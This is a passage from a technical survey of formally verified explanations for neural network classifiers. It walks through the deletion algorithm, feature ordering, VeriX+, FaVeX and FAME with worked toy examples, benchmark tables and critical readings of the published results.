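The perturbation region lets every free feature vary independently, so it includes combinations of values that never occur in practice. Suppose x3 = −x1 in every real input to the toy network. The counterexample x1 = x3 = 1 is then impossible, and B can score at most 2 on the remaining inputs. The prediction is A for every realistic input within radius 1, so the right explanation is the empty set. The standard definition still gives {1} and {3} because it includes the impossible counterexample.

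The guarantee still holds despite this objection, because a prediction that holds for every input in the region also holds for the realistic ones. However, unrealistic counterexamples can make an explanation less minimal by forcing it to include features that realistic inputs would not require.

Several researchers try to make the region more realistic. Kolárik and colleagues limit each feature to a finite range because training data cover only such a range and a network behaves unpredictably far outside it. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that the counterexamples stay within the data distribution. Neither measure would remove the problem in the toy example, because both restrict how far each feature can move but not which values can occur together. For text, La Malfa and colleagues come closer by letting the embedding vary within the smallest box that contains the k words nearest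 to the original word. This bases the region on actual replacement words, but the box also contains points that correspond to no word, and neighbouring words still vary independently of each other.

Unrealistic inputs should be kept when an attacker can choose the input, because the guarantee should then cover odd combinations of values, even if this makes the explanation larger. Removing them makes sense when the aim is to understand how a network treats ordinary cases, since covering them only adds features that the user doesn't need.

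## Testing features one by one or in blocks

Most tools find minimal explanations with a simple loop, the deletion algorithm. It comes from a method that John Chinneck and Erik Dravnieks published in 1991 for finding the conflicting constraints in a linear program that has no solution. Wu and colleagues built their explanation tool, VeriX, on it. The loop starts with every feature fixed and goes through the features in some traversal order:

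1. Take the next feature, and ask the verifier whether the prediction holds when this feature and all the features already freed vary together.
2. If the verifier proves that it does, keep the feature free.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample or can't decide, fix the feature at its original value for good.

After the last feature is tested, the features that are still fixed form the explanation. Each successful test covers all the free features together, so the last successful test proves that the explanation is sufficient. With a complete verifier, one pass produces a minimal explanation, because every counterexample found during the pass stays valid.

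On the toy network at radius 1, suppose the loop tests the features in the order 2, 3, 1. With linear bounds, B scores at most 1 when feature 2 is free and at most 2 when features 2 and 3 are free. Both bounds are below 2.6, so the two features stay free. Freeing feature 1 as well raises the bound to 4, so the loop fixes feature 1 and returns {1}. Exact analysis gives the same answer. With intervals, the loop can free only feature 2, because the bound is 3 for {2, 3} and 4 for {1, 2}. It therefore fixes features 3 and 1 and returns {1, 3}.

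When features are tested in the order 1, 2, 3, exact analysis frees features 1 and 2 and returns {3}. With linear bounds, the loop frees feature 1, but the bound for {1, 2} is 3, so it fixes feature 2. The bound for {1, 3} is also 3, so it fixes feature 3 too and returns {2, 3}. There is a real counterexample for feature 3 but none for feature 2, which the loop kept only because the bound was loose.

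Wu and colleagues measured this loss on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. On MNIST at a radius of 0.05, a complete verifier gave explanations of 181 pixels on average and took 175 seconds. A single DeepPoly pass per query cut the time to 106 seconds but raised the size to 331 pixels. On GTSRB the radius was only 0.005, where bounds alone are usually enough to answer the query. DeepPoly's explanations had 385 pixels, compared with 357 for the complete verifier, and it saved no time.

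### Traversal order

The order in which features are tested affects the result even when the verifier is perfect. On the toy network, it determines whether the result is {1} or {3}, which have the same size. In the admissions example from the previous section, the order also changes the size of the explanation. Testing good grades first frees them and leaves an explanation with three features. Testing the first application and then the exam frees both and leaves only work experience and good grades.

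With a complete verifier, the loop can return any minimal explanation if it tests the features in the right order. Suppose X is a minimal explanation and the loop tests its features last. Every feature outside X passes its test, because fixing X is enough to guarantee the prediction. Every feature in X then fails, because removing it from X would lose that guarantee. So some order leads to the minimum explanation, but finding that order is as hard as finding the explanation itself.

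Features tested early have few other free features to combine with, so they are easy to drop from the explanation, while features tested late tend to stay in it. A good order therefore tests the least important features first, but the user is running the algorithm to find out which features are important. Practical tools start with a rough ranking that is quick to compute. A bad ranking makes the explanation larger but can't make it unsound.

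VeriX orders the features heuristically, by changing one at a time and measuring how far the network's confidence in its prediction falls. For traffic signs it sets the pixel to zero. Zeroing would not change the black background of a digit, so for MNIST it inverts the pixel's brightness instead. This order gave explanations of 181 pixels on MNIST, against 294 for random orders, and 357 on GTSRB, against 384. Wu and colleagues also ran 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and almost all of them gave larger explanations than the VeriX order did. All of these explanations carry the same guarantee, so a smaller one is easier to read but no more reliable, although Wu and colleagues suggest using size as a rough proxy for how trustworthy an explanation is.

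Wu, Li and colleagues improved the ranking in VeriX+, described in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and published at AAAI 2026 as *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*. They argue that the VeriX order relies on setting pixels to zero or inverting them, which has little to do with the changes of at most ε that the explanation covers. For each feature, VeriX+ instead lets only that feature vary by at most ε and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's logit. It then tests the features with the highest bounds first. On a convolutional network for GTSRB, this ranking cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356.

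De Palma and colleagues changed the ranking again for their algorithm, FaVeX. They rank features by the lower bound on the margin, because a prediction can flip when another class's score rises, even if the predicted class's score stays the same. The toy network is an extreme case because A's logit is always 2.6, so the VeriX+ ranking ties all three features. With linear bounds, the margin is at least 0.6 with feature 1 free and at least 1.6 with feature 2 or 3 free. Ranking by these bounds therefore tests feature 1 last, which leads to the explanation {1}.

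The measured gains from ranking by margin are uneven, although the argument for it is convincing. De Palma and colleagues compared the rankings on FC-50x2, a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ranking by margin gave 204 features on average, against 223 for the VeriX+ order and 311 for the VeriX order. On GTSRB, the margin and VeriX+ orders were almost equal. On MNIST, the VeriX+ order gave the fewest features, 77. Ranking by margin gave 83 with plain intervals and a worse result, 102, with α-CROWN, even though the α-CROWN bounds are tighter.

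All of these rankings come from changing one feature at a time, while the loop tests features jointly. Measuring each pixel's individual effect more accurately doesn't necessarily better predict its effect alongside hundreds of others.

### Testing blocks of features

One query per feature is slow when most features turn out to be removable, so VeriX+ tests them in blocks. It checks whether all the features in the first half of the order can vary at once, along with everything already free. If so, it frees the whole block after a single query. If not, it splits the block in half and tries again, down to single features. It then handles the second half of the order the same way.

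With a complete verifier, this binary search returns the same explanation as testing one feature at a time. A block passes exactly when all its features would have passed in turn, because the last of those tests is the test of the whole block and the earlier ones cover smaller regions.

On the toy network, with features tested in the order 2, 3, 1, block testing with linear bounds takes two queries instead of the three needed to test features one by one. The first query frees features 2 and 3 together, and the second rejects feature 1. With intervals, the query on the block {2, 3} fails, so the search has to split the block and uses four queries in total.

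On large inputs, binary search needs only two queries if every feature is removable. If none is, the recurrence that Wu and colleagues give for VeriX+ implies about 1.65 queries per feature. That is roughly 1,300 for an MNIST image, compared with 784 when pixels are tested one at a time. Binary search saves the most time when explanations are small and the feature order groups removable features into long runs. On a convolutional MNIST network with explanations of 106 pixels, it cut the average time from 399 seconds to 46. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with explanations of 589 pixels out of 1,024, the time fell only from 358 seconds to 292.

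VeriX+ also saves time inside each query. To prove a prediction, its verifier has to rule out every other class separately, but it can stop and reject the feature as soon as it finds one that can outscore the predicted class. VeriX+ therefore checks the other classes from highest to lowest score on the original input, since the runner-up is the most likely to overtake the predicted class. On the convolutional GTSRB network, this ordering alone reduced the time from 1,898 seconds to 1,313.

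As an alternative to binary search, Wu and colleagues adapted QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004. When the first half of a block fails, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting anything. If the second half passes, the algorithm frees it first, which in effect changes the traversal order. This sometimes produces smaller explanations but takes more queries. On a fully connected GTSRB network with the old VeriX ranking, explanations shrank from 529 pixels to 485. With the new ranking, the order was already good and explanations shrank only from 333.6 pixels to 333.4, while the time rose from 150 seconds to 196.

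Combining the new ranking, binary search and the check on rivals cut explanations for the convolutional GTSRB network from 569 pixels to 356, and the time per explanation from 1,898 seconds to 251. These are large gains, but on very small networks. De Palma and colleagues say that VeriX and VeriX+ scale to networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs when the explanation has to be provably minimal.

Wu and colleagues also found that a large explanation can signal a wrong prediction. On one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. Size also helps to detect images of a kind the network was not meant to classify. When they gave a digit classifier a traffic sign and a digit, the traffic sign had the larger explanation about 98 per cent of the time. With CIFAR-10 photographs in place of traffic signs, the figure was 93 per cent.

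### FaVeX

Successive queries in the deletion algorithm are nearly identical, since each usually frees one more feature than the last, but VeriX and VeriX+ start every query from scratch. FaVeX carries over two kinds of information from one query to the next and uses binary search more selectively.

**Reusing cases.** When branch and bound proves a property, it ends with a list of cases, each defined by the signs of some units' incoming sums. FaVeX stores this list and starts the next query from it. On the toy network, proving that {1, 2} is safe to free took three cases, defined by the signs of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. For the next query, {1, 2, 3}, FaVeX would start with those three cases and skip the splits that led to them. This is sound because every input falls into one of the cases, whichever features are free. The verifier must still compute new bounds for each case because the region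 has grown.

Reuse can also slow verification, because a long list of cases takes time to go through even when the new query is easy. FaVeX therefore discards the list when it exceeds a set limit. It also discards the list after a timeout in one-by-one testing, since the verifier would probably fail on the same cases again.

A verifier usually searches the whole region for counterexamples, moving in whichever direction reduces the margin. FaVeX first tries a quick search of this kind. If that fails, it returns to the input where the previous query came closest to flipping the prediction and varies only the new feature, holding the others fixed. In the toy network with features 1 and 2 free, B's highest score is 2, when x1 is 1, and that input isn't a counterexample. Starting from there and varying only x3, the search finds one at x3 = 1, where B scores 3.

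FaVeX runs 128 of these narrow searches in parallel, including one from each end of the new feature's range. They can miss counterexamples elsewhere in the region, so if they find none, FaVeX runs branch and bound as usual.

FaVeX begins with binary search and gives each block query a tenth of the normal time limit. The first time a single feature fails its test, FaVeX stops testing blocks and tests all the remaining features one at a time. It does this because a good order puts the removable features first, so after one failure, another long run of removable features is unlikely and testing blocks would mostly add failed queries.

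De Palma and colleagues added the changes to binary search one after another and measured the effect of each. Every row below uses the same verifier and traversal order, so the explanations are almost identical and the rows differ mainly in time. Times are averages in seconds over 100 images on FC-50x2.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 468.23 | 688.24 |
| Binary search | 197.55 | 476.55 |
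| … with reused cases | 110.91 | 275.47 |
| … and the narrowed search | 25.13 | 55.40 |
| … and the switch to single features (FaVeX) | 13.92 | 30.48 |

FaVeX is about 14 times as fast as binary search on CIFAR-10 and 16 times as fast on GTSRB. The narrowed search contributes the most to this speedup. An average CIFAR-10 explanation has 204 features, and each needs a counterexample to show that the explanation is minimal. When FaVeX finds one quickly, it avoids a run of branch and bound.

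### Verifier-optimal explanations

Larger networks remain difficult even for faster methods. De Palma and colleagues also tested CNN-7, a convolutional network with seven layers, 17 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLUs. With 60 seconds per query, FaVeX took 14,318 seconds, about four hours, to explain one MNIST image with the standard deletion algorithm. On average it kept 452 of the 784 pixels, all because the verifier failed to decide and none because it found a counterexample.

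Their remedy is to change what happens after an undecided query. The standard algorithm fixes the feature, just as if the verifier had found a counterexample. The new version marks the feature as unknown and lets it keep varying in all later tests. Later tests then cover a larger region, where counterexamples are easier to find. At the end, every feature belongs to one of three groups:

- **Invariants** are the features that the verifier has proved can all vary together without changing the prediction.
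- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier found a counterexample, with the invariants and unknowns also free to vary. "Confirmed" is a clearer name for them here.
- **Unknowns** are features for which the verifier reached no answer.

The explanation consists of the confirmed and unknown features together. De Palma and colleagues call it verifier-optimal if it meets three conditions. First, the verifier can prove the prediction when the invariants are free, but not when any one more feature is free. Second, it can neither prove the prediction nor find a counterexample when the invariants and unknowns are all free. Third, it finds a counterexample when any confirmed feature is also free. With a complete verifier there are no unknowns, and the definition reduces to that of an ordinary minimal explanation.

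The example is the breast-cancer classifier from the previous section, for which the standard algorithm returned {6, 7, 9} with a counterexample only for 6. The nine input values lie between 0.2 and 1.0, and the radius is 0.6. Both versions test the features in order, free 1 to 5, find a counterexample for 6 and run out of time on 7. The standard algorithm then fixes 7 and proves that 8 is safe to free. The new version lets 7 vary and finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9, so it returns {6, 7, 8, 9} with only 7 unknown.

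De Palma and colleagues consider the larger explanation more informative because it separates the decisive features 6, 8 and 9 from the less important 7. The example doesn't really support that ranking. The standard run had already proved that features 1 to 5 and 8 can vary safely together while 7 stays fixed, so the counterexample for 8 must also change 7. It is therefore evidence about the pair and gives no reason to rank 8 above 7.

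The same proof means the example fails the first condition of the definition, since the verifier can prove the prediction with the invariants and feature 8 free. The algorithm misses this because it never tests 8 with 7 fixed. A second pass that tested each confirmed feature with only the invariants free would catch such cases, but it would need more queries. Fixing 6, 7, 8 and 9 still guarantees the prediction, although 8 isn't needed.

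### Results on larger networks

The practical benefit is clear on the two larger networks that De Palma and colleagues tested. CNN-3 is a three-layer network with about 25,000 ReLUs. FaVeX computed both kinds of explanation. The figures below are averages over ten images for CNN-3 but only three for CNN-7, so those for CNN-7 are rough.

| Network and data | Explanation | Features kept | Confirmed | Time (s) |
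|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST | standard | 248 | 0 | 2,690 |
| | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 613 |
| CNN-3, CIFAR-10 | standard | 461 | 0 | 8,984 |
| | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 1,151 |
| CNN-7, MNIST | standard | 452 | 0 | 14,318 |
| | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 4,447 |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | standard | 731 | 0 | 25,487 |
| | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 6,533 |

The new explanations take between an eighth and a third as long to compute, because a query stops as soon as it finds a counterexample. They are less than 3 per cent larger. Once a feature is unknown, the verifier can free another only by proving the prediction over a region that includes the one it just failed on, which is rarely possible. The small difference in size suggests that the standard algorithm also frees few features after its first timeouts.

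Most of the speed here comes from the new definition, and FaVeX's other techniques help less than they did on small networks. On CNN-7 with MNIST, binary search took 9,165 seconds, compared with 7,980 for testing one feature at a time, because the explanations are so large. Reusing cases made almost no difference. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the number of ReLUs, since a split that helped with one query is unlikely to help with the next. The narrowed search did help, reducing the time from 9,116 seconds to 5,407 and raising the number of confirmed pixels from 151 to 196. On CIFAR-10, however, the complete FaVeX was only about 5 per cent faster than testing one feature at a time.

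The guarantee, which heatmaps lack, covers the confirmed and unknown features together. For CNN-7 on MNIST, fixing all 457 pixels in the explanation provably keeps the prediction constant, but nobody has proved that fixing only the 207 confirmed ones would. The confirmed pixels alone are easier to interpret. De Palma and colleagues show a digit whose confirmed pixels trace a recognisable change into another digit, while the full explanation covers too much of the image to be meaningful.

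The split between confirmed and unknown features also depends on the traversal order. On CNN-7 with CIFAR-10, three rankings gave explanations of almost the same size, between 729 and 736 features. The number of confirmed features varied more: 522 when ranking by the VeriX+ bound, 513 by the margin with interval bounds, and 467 by the margin with α-CROWN bounds.

Even settings unrelated to the network can change whether a feature is confirmed or "unknown". On MNIST, raising the limit on stored cases from 25 to 500 lowered the number of confirmed pixels from 207 to 186. The limit exists only to save time, but every query has a deadline, so anything that affects speed can affect which queries finish. An "unknown" result therefore depends on the verifier and the particular run, and a faster computer might well confirm more features.

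CNN-3 and CNN-7 were also favourable cases because they were trained with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, yet computing an explanation for CNN-7 still took more than an hour per image. De Palma and colleagues note that such networks are small compared with those in many real applications.

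## Ruling out many features at once from linear bounds

The deletion algorithm and its faster variants use little more than the verdict from each query. A linear bound also gives a separate coefficient for each feature, which limits how much that feature could add to a rival class's score. Boumazouza and colleagues use these coefficients in FAME (Formal Abstract Minimal Explanation), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. FAME can free hundreds of features after a single analysis.

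### Why counterexamples combine and proofs do not

Even if a tool can free each of several features alone, that doesn't justify freeing them together, as with features 1 and 3 of the toy network. However, the tool can fix several features at once if each has its own counterexample.

As in the deletion algorithm, a counterexample stays valid however many other features become free later, so a tool can search for counterexamples for all features in parallel and fix every feature for which it finds one. On the toy network at a radius of 3, setting any single feature to 3 gives B a score of at least 3, which is higher than A's 2.6. Three independent searches would be enough to show that all three features belong in the explanation.

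Freeing another feature enlarges the region, so an earlier proof no longer applies. To free several features together, a tool needs a bound that holds when all of them vary at once.

### The batch certificate

FAME gets such a bound from CROWN. In the simplest version, the analysis lets every feature vary by up to ε. For each rival class i, it returns a linear function that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted class c, meaning the rival's logit minus the predicted class's logit. Written around the original input x, the bound is

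fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ),

where bᵢ is the value of the bound at the original input. If bᵢ is negative, the rival is provably behind there, and −bᵢ is the budget that the features can use up before the proof fails.

The cost cᵢⱼ of feature j is the largest value that its term wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) can take. If the feature can move by ε in either direction, the cost is |wᵢⱼ|·ε. Now take a set A of features and an input that differs from x only in those features. The terms for all the other features are zero, so

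fᵢ(x′) − f_c(x′) ≤ bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over the features j in A.

If the costs add up to less than the budget for every rival, no rival can catch up with the predicted class, and the features outside A are a sufficient explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues call the largest right-hand side over all rivals the abstract batch certificate, Φ(A), and they free A when Φ(A) ≤ 0. (At exactly zero the proof still allows a tie, so a strict inequality would be safer.)

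On the toy network at radius 1, the chords from the first section give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 and h3 ≤ x3/2 + 0.5 over the full region. Subtracting A's constant score of 2.6 gives

B's lead ≤ x1 + x3/2 − 0.1.

All three features are 0 at the original input, so the budget is 0.1. Freeing feature 1 would use 1, freeing feature 2 would use 0 and freeing feature 3 would use 0.5. Only feature 2 fits the budget, so FAME frees it alone.

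The certificate can add up how much each feature could lower the bound because a linear function has no interactions between its features. The network does have interactions, and the analysis accounts for them by lowering the constant term. A's true lead at the original input is 2.6, but the bound guarantees only 0.1, so the relaxation loses 2.5 before any feature changes. Much of this loss comes from combinations that can't occur when only feature 2 or 3 is free.

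A feature's contribution to the total is never negative, because a free feature can always keep its original value. For a given set of bounds, adding features to A therefore never lowers the total, so if no single feature fits within the budget, no larger set does either.

One backward pass through the network gives the costs of all the features, and a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. VeriX+ and FaVeX need a separate bound for each feature just to choose a traversal order.

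The certificate needs only a lower and an upper limit for each feature, so it also works for discrete data. A feature that can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 gets the interval [1, 4]. A feature that can only be 1 or 4 gets the same interval, which is sound but includes impossible values. Boumazouza and colleagues note that unordered categories usually enter a network as 0-or-1 inputs, one for each category. Intervals can represent each of these inputs, but they also allow two of them to be 1 at once, which would mean belonging to two categories.

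### Choosing the features to free

Freeing as many features as possible has now become a packing problem. Let yⱼ be 1 if FAME frees feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise Σⱼ yⱼ, subject to Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ −bᵢ for every rival i.

This is a multidimensional knapsack problem, in which the features are the items and each rival class has its own weight limit. With two classes there is only one limit, and taking the lightest features first gives the best answer. With more classes the problem is NP-hard. An integer-programming solver can find the exact optimum for moderately large inputs, but Boumazouza and colleagues usually use a greedy rule instead.

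The rule divides each cost by the budget for that rival and gives each feature a score equal to its worst ratio. It then goes through the features from the lowest score up, frees each one that still fits, and skips the others. In the authors' example, the budgets against two rivals are 10 and 20:

| Feature | Cost against rival 1 | Cost against rival 2 | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
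| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees feature 3 first and then feature 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing feature 2 as well would raise the first total to 12, so it stays fixed. No choice frees more features, because freeing all three would exceed the first budget.

The greedy rule can miss the optimum. Suppose the budget for each of the two rivals is 10, and three features use up (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6) of these budgets. The rule takes the first feature because its worst ratio, 0.5, is the lowest, and then neither of the others fits. Skipping the first feature would have left room for both. This kind of mistake makes the explanation larger but never unsound, because the rule checks every set against the same certificate.

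In tests on four image classifiers, greedy explanations after one round had only six to nine more features on average than those from the exact solver, out of totals between about 180 and 450. The greedy rule was 9 to 13 times as fast.

### Limiting how many features vary

A bound over the full region can be too loose for FAME to free any features. If the radius in the toy network rises from 1 to 1.1, the constant term in the bound on B's lead rises from −0.1 to 0.15. This leaves no budget, so FAME can't free even feature 2, although freeing it would use none of the budget.

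FAME's remedy is to analyse a smaller region, in which any feature may vary but at most m of them do so in the same input. Boumazouza and colleagues say that earlier verification research had studied similar limits but that nobody had used them for this kind of explanation. For m = 1 and a radius of 1.1, the sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 stay within [−1.1, 1.1] rather than [−2.2, 2.2]. The chords are lower, and the bound becomes

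B's lead ≤ x1 + x3/2 − 0.95.

The budget is now 0.95, and feature 2 fits easily. Feature 3 would use 0.55 of it and would also fit, but FAME can't use this bound to free both, because the bound doesn't cover inputs in which two features vary. A set chosen under a limit of m must therefore have at most m features. The published pseudocode checks the limit before adding a feature, so a literal implementation could free one feature too many.

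A larger m allows more features into the set but loosens the bounds and shrinks the budget. FAME tries every m from 1 to the number of features that are still fixed and keeps the largest set it finds.

It then repeats the search, letting the newly freed features vary without restriction and at most m of the others vary with them. Each round computes new bounds and costs, and the search stops when a round frees no features. FAME differs most from VeriX+ here, because VeriX+ keeps the same traversal order. A feature's cost can be too high over the full region, then fall low enough to free the feature once the analysis rules out most of the combinations that made the bound loose.

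Features from earlier rounds are still free, so their costs have to count against the budget in every later round. The pseudocode doesn't show this. It starts each round with an empty set and adds up only the costs of the new features, which would not guarantee the prediction for the combined set.

On the toy network at radius 1, repeating the search gains nothing. After the first round frees feature 2, the next region with m = 1 contains the inputs where features 1 and 2 both vary and those where features 2 and 3 both vary. One linear bound has to cover both cases. The two sums still range over [−2, 2] in the first case, so the budget stays at 0.1.

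### Testing the remaining features

FAME then tests the remaining features individually. Each test adds one feature to those already free and computes a fresh bound for exactly that set. For features 2 and 3 on the toy network, the bound is

B's lead ≤ x3/2 − 1.1,

which is at most −0.6, so FAME frees feature 3. Feature 1 fails whether its test comes before or after this one, and the explanation is {1}. Using the same linear bounds, the deletion algorithm returned the larger set {2, 3} when it tested the features in the order 1, 2, 3. FAME avoids that result here because its costs show that feature 2 is the cheapest to free.

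Boumazouza and colleagues say that FAME removes the need for a traversal order, but this is true only of the rounds that free features in batches, where the costs determine which features to take. The individual tests still go through the features in some order, as does the exact stage that can follow. In their pseudocode, the scan restarts from the beginning after each success, so the number of bound computations can grow with the square of the number of features. They also describe a version with binary search, borrowed from VeriX+.

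At this point, CROWN can't remove another feature from the abstract explanation, though an exact verifier might. To find out, the authors first run a quick gradient-based attack for each feature in the explanation. They fix every feature for which an attack succeeds and pass the rest to VeriX+, which uses the exact verifier Marabou. If Marabou settles every query, the final explanation is minimal in the ordinary sense.

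Bounds are tightest when few features are free, while attacks become more effective as more features are freed and the region grows. Running the attacks last therefore makes sense, since most of the irrelevant features are free by then.

### Results on four small networks

The main experiments use networks that Wu and colleagues trained for VeriX+. The radius is 0.05 for MNIST digits and 0.01 for GTSRB traffic signs. FC means fully connected and CNN means convolutional. The table gives the average number of features in the explanation and the average time. All the FAME columns use the greedy rule.

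| Network | VeriX+ | FAME, one round | FAME, refined | FAME with exact stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280.16 (13.87 s) | 448.37 (0.35 s) | 225.14 (8.78 s) | 224.41 (13.72 s) |
| MNIST-CNN | 159.78 (56.72 s) | 190.29 (0.51 s) | 122.09 (5.60 s) | 113.53 (33.75 s) |
| GTSRB-FC | 313.42 (56.18 s) | 243.18 (0.97 s) | 332.74 (5.26 s) | 332.66 (9.26 s) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338.28 (185.03 s) | 379.34 (1.35 s) | 322.42 (7.42 s) | 322.42 (138.12 s) |

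In their abstract, Boumazouza and colleagues claim "consistent gains in both explanation size and runtime" over VeriX+. The table supports this for the two convolutional networks. On MNIST-FC, FAME with the exact stage gives explanations 20 per cent smaller but takes almost the same time. On GTSRB-FC it is six times as fast, but its explanations are 6 per cent larger.

FAME's largest reported speed-up over VeriX+ is 25-fold, from 185.03 seconds to 7.42 on GTSRB-CNN. The faster time doesn't include proving that the explanations are minimal, while most of VeriX+'s computation goes into that proof. With the exact stage included, FAME takes 138.12 seconds, only about a quarter less than VeriX+. The 25-fold figure is a fair measure for users who want a sound explanation and don't mind a few unnecessary features.

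FAME's explanations, though not proved minimal, can be smaller than the minimal ones from VeriX+ because minimal explanations of the same prediction can differ in size. FAME's costs evidently led to better choices on three of the four networks.

This advantage in size is less certain than it appears in the table, because the VeriX+ column comes from a new run. Wu and colleagues originally reported averages of 179.5 features for MNIST-FC and 100.8 for MNIST-CNN, using the same networks and radii, the same kind of ordering, and binary search. Both are smaller than FAME's final averages of 224.41 and 113.53. On traffic signs the original averages were 333.6 and 355.8, slightly larger than FAME's. Both groups started with 100 images and averaged over those whose predictions could change within the radius, but they may not have used the same images. They also used different software to compute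 bounds. Neither difference obviously explains why the new VeriX+ average on MNIST-FC is more than 50% higher than the original.

Refinement helps most on the digit networks. On MNIST-CNN it reduces explanations by 36 per cent, from 190.29 features to 122.09. FAME's explanations were noticeably larger without the limit on how many features may vary. Solving each packing problem exactly no longer helps once the rounds repeat, because the best set in one round need not lead to the best final result. On the digit networks, the greedy rule gave slightly smaller explanations than the exact solver, with 225.14 features against 229.73 on MNIST-FC.

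On GTSRB-FC, one round leaves an average of 243.18 features fixed, but refinement leaves 332.74. Refinement should only free more features, so the average couldn't grow if both figures cover the same images. Boumazouza and colleagues don't explain the increase. The discrepancy matters because the one-round explanations, if sound, are the smallest in the row and took less than a second.

Their estimate of how far FAME's explanations are from minimal also needs care. They give an average "distance to minimality" of 44.21 features for MNIST-FC and 104.09 for MNIST-CNN. The table in their paper labels these numbers "candidate-set", and they appear to count the features that the attacks left unsettled. The exact stage removed far fewer:

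| Network | Features left unsettled | Features removed by the exact stage |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 44.21 | 0.73 |
| MNIST-CNN | 104.09 | 8.56 |
| GTSRB-FC | 11.93 | 0.08 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 219.57 | 0.00 |

The larger numbers are thus worst-case limits, known before the exact verifier runs. The smaller numbers measure what the verifier achieved, and they are more favourable to FAME. On GTSRB-CNN, the exact stage added about 130 seconds per image and removed no features. If Marabou answered every query, the explanations found with the linear bounds were already minimal, and the exact stage only proved that they were.

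These results come from very small networks, although the abstract describes them as "medium- to large-scale". Each of the four has 20 ReLU units, according to the authors' own descriptions. Exact methods can also handle networks of this size. De Palma and colleagues tested FaVeX on fully connected networks with the same two hidden layers of ten units, though at larger radii. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as the earlier search methods while still using an exact solver.

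### Results on a residual network

ResNet-2B, a small residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, is a harder test. Some of its connections skip over layers, and it has five convolutional layers, with more than 2,000 ReLUs in the first alone. Boumazouza and colleagues treated each of the 1,024 pixels as one feature, so freeing a pixel lets all three of its colour values vary. They used a perturbation radius of 2/255, the same as in the network's training. VeriX+ with Marabou ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished on every image the team processed.

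| Version of FAME | Pixels freed, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| One round | 5.53 |
| Repeated rounds | 476.38 |
| Full pipeline | 240.84 |

One round took about 51 seconds and freed almost no pixels, because the bounds over the full region were too loose. Repeating the rounds under a limit on how many pixels vary raised the average number of freed pixels to 476.38, nearly half the image, and took about 32 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. The limit matters far more on this network than on the small ones, where a single round already frees hundreds of features.

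The fall to 240.84 in the full pipeline is hard to reconcile with the algorithm. After the repeated rounds, the algorithm only tests the remaining pixels individually, which can free more of them but can't fix any that were already freed. Boumazouza and colleagues say only that the full pipeline includes "final safety checks" and that its average covers "the full dataset". The checks may have rejected some of the sets from the repeated rounds, or the earlier average may have left out images on which FAME freed few pixels. If the code, like the pseudocode, counts only the new features' contributions to the bounds in each round, some sets would fail a later check.

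A smaller inconsistency also suggests that the averages may not all cover the same images. The greedy rule freed 5.53 pixels on average in one round, more than the 5.37 freed by the supposedly optimal solver. That can't happen on the same problems unless the solver stopped early.

Until someone explains the difference, 240.84 is the safer figure, because it describes the pipeline's final output. It leaves about 783 pixels fixed, or three-quarters of the image. An explanation of that size still carries a guarantee, but a reader learns little from it about what in the photograph led to the prediction. The authors attribute the size to CROWN's loose bounds on deep networks and expect tighter bounds, such as those from α-CROWN, to free more pixels.

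They also say that, to the best of their knowledge, these are the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture. That may be right for residual networks, but not if complexity means size. In another 2026 paper, De Palma and colleagues explained predictions of CNN-7, a far larger network, and their radius on CIFAR-10 was 16/255, eight times the radius used here.

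## Explaining a smaller network that stands in for the original

FAME and the deletion algorithm both analyse the whole network in every query. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) run the queries on a smaller network instead. They build it so that any set of features sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

Shrinking the network simplifies the problem in a different way from the abstract domains in earlier sections. A zonotope encloses the values of the units but leaves the network as it is, so 1,000 hidden units still need 1,000 separate bounds. Bassan and colleagues remove units from the network and replace them with constants known only to lie within certain limits. For each input, the smaller network returns a set of possible outputs that always contains the original network's output. Proving anything about the smaller network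 still requires a verifier. They use CORA, which encloses values in zonotopes, so the method combines both kinds of simplification.

### Merging units

The merging rule comes from Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*. It works on one hidden layer at a time:

1. Compute an interval that contains each unit's output over the whole perturbation region.
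2. Group the units whose intervals all lie within a tolerance δ of a common value.
3. Delete the grouped units, multiply their intervals by their outgoing weights, and add the results to the constants in the next layer. Those constants then become intervals too.

The rule is sound whichever units it groups, because each unit contributes its own interval. The tolerance controls how much precision the grouping loses, since a unit with a narrow interval is nearly constant. Sigmoid units, which squash their input to a value between 0 and 1, often stay close to one end of that range throughout the region. A ReLU unit whose incoming sum is always negative outputs exactly 0, so deleting it loses nothing. Images also contain many similar pixels. In a CIFAR-10 photograph of a truck, 21 groups covered all 3,072 colour values at a radius of 0.01.

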